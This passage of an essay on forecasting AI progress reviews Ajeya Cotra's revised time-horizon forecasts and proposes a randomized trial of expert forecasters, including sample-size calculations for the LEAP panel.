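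Her new guess is close to what METR's fastest trend would have given. With a doubling time of 89 days, 4 hours 49 minutes becomes about 110 hours by the end of 2026. METR published that doubling time two weeks after her January forecast. She knew about the possible acceleration when she made that forecast, but gave it little weight until a new model convinced her.

Cotra's revision may not have made her forecast more accurate. Todd's indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models in late 2026 is closer to her original forecast of 24 hours than to her revised forecast of 100. If he is right, her original forecast was a little low, and she raised it too far in response to the new evidence.

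In August, she reviewed ten other forecasts for 2026, described in Planned Obsolescence. She had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's ability by the end of the year, and five harder ones about a 20% chance. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a passable visual novel. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. AI had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, the mathematics paper.

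Cotra judged that AI was completing the tasks 30–50% faster than she had expected. But if the year ends with four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones done, the result will match her probabilities exactly, with a Brier score of 0.16. Yes-or-no questions with a single deadline count a task done in May the same as one done in December. Researchers would also need to ask experts for dates to find out whether a method corrects their sense of pace.

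Her long-range forecasts have sometimes changed without any new evidence. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that an earlier revision of her timelines came mostly from thinking and talking about the subject, and less from events. In a study where experts make a forecast, receive a prompt and forecast again, this kind of change could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Such a study would need a control group that spends just as long thinking.

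### A trial that could settle the question

A trial could test the competing predictions directly by varying whether experts recall a base rate or receive one. It would randomly assign them to three groups:

- The control group restates each question in its own words.
- The recall group names a set of similar past milestones and writes down from memory how often or how quickly AI reached them.
- The record group reads the actual figures for a set that the organisers have chosen.

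If experts already make good use of the record, all three groups should be about equally accurate. If they know it but don't use it, recalling it should help about as much as reading it. If they don't know it, only reading it should help. If the prompts lead people to count the base rate twice, the control group should do best.

Half of each group would also extend a measured trend before answering. Every expert would then count in both the base-rate comparison and the trend comparison, but the results would be easy to interpret only if neither method changed the effect of the other. All the experts would see the same question wording and the same current scores, which the organisers would check on the day.

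The organisers should test what the experts know about current AI about a week before the forecasts, since a test immediately beforehand could remind them of it. They could ask for the best current scores on ten benchmarks and the longest tasks that models can complete, and grade the answers by how far off they are. Job titles and citations would be poor substitutes for this test, judging by the results for academics in *Predicting Experimental Results*.

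The survey might have 40 questions that resolve after three, 12 or 24 months. About 30 would concern AI, with thresholds both above and below the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked LEAP's panel about time horizons, and those questions could serve as a model. Some of the AI questions should concern its effects on people's work because, as Cotra points out, tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. The remaining ten would be about other technologies, to detect a prompt that simply makes people more optimistic or pessimistic.

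### How many experts it would take

Suppose the control group has a mean Brier score of 0.20, and the trial should be able to detect a 10% improvement, to 0.18. Assume also that individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.08^2}{0.02^2} \approx 251$$

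experts. Two groups need about 500 people and three about 750. LEAP has 339 experts in all, and fewer answer any given survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The others were economists and policy researchers, who may follow AI less closely.

The table shows the smallest gain that a two-group trial could reliably detect. The last column shows the smallest detectable difference, in percentage points, between the gains of the better-informed half of the experts and those of the less-informed half.

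| Experts taking part | Per group | Smallest detectable gain | Smallest detectable difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 (LEAP's second survey) | 138 | 13% | 27 points |
| 339 (all of LEAP's experts) | 169 | 12% | 24 points |
| 502 | 251 | 10% | 20 points |
| 1,580 (AI Impacts' latest survey) | 790 | 6% | 11 points |

The differences in the last column are twice the gains because the trial has to estimate each gain from half as many people and then subtract one from the other. With LEAP's panel, the trial could detect a difference only if the method helped one half far more than the other. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 2,000 experts. A survey as large as AI Impacts' comes close, though its respondents would have to spend much longer on the questions. Using each person's exact knowledge score instead of dividing people into two halves would also help somewhat.

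These numbers depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. At 0.05, about 98 experts per group would be enough to detect the 10% gain, but at 0.12, each group would need about 565. Adjusting for past accuracy could reduce the number of experts needed. The Forecasting Research Institute intends to identify LEAP's most accurate forecasters, so it will have earlier scores for many panelists. If those scores had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure) with the new ones, each group would need about 161 experts. Two groups of that size would just fit within the full panel, but not within the 277 who answered the second survey.

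The organisers should also compare the groups' pooled forecasts, because a gain for individuals may largely disappear when their forecasts are averaged. In an earlier version of the key-pressing study, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) found that academics' forecasts were off by 8% of the score on average, while the average of those forecasts was off by 5%. Averaging removed more than a third of the error, and a prompt that reduces the same random errors would improve the pooled forecast little.

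AI milestones tend to arrive together, so one trial has too few independent outcomes, and recruiting more experts can't make up for that. The organisers would have to repeat the trial with new questions over several years. They would also have to retest the experts' knowledge each time, because someone who knew the leading models in one round might not know them in the next.
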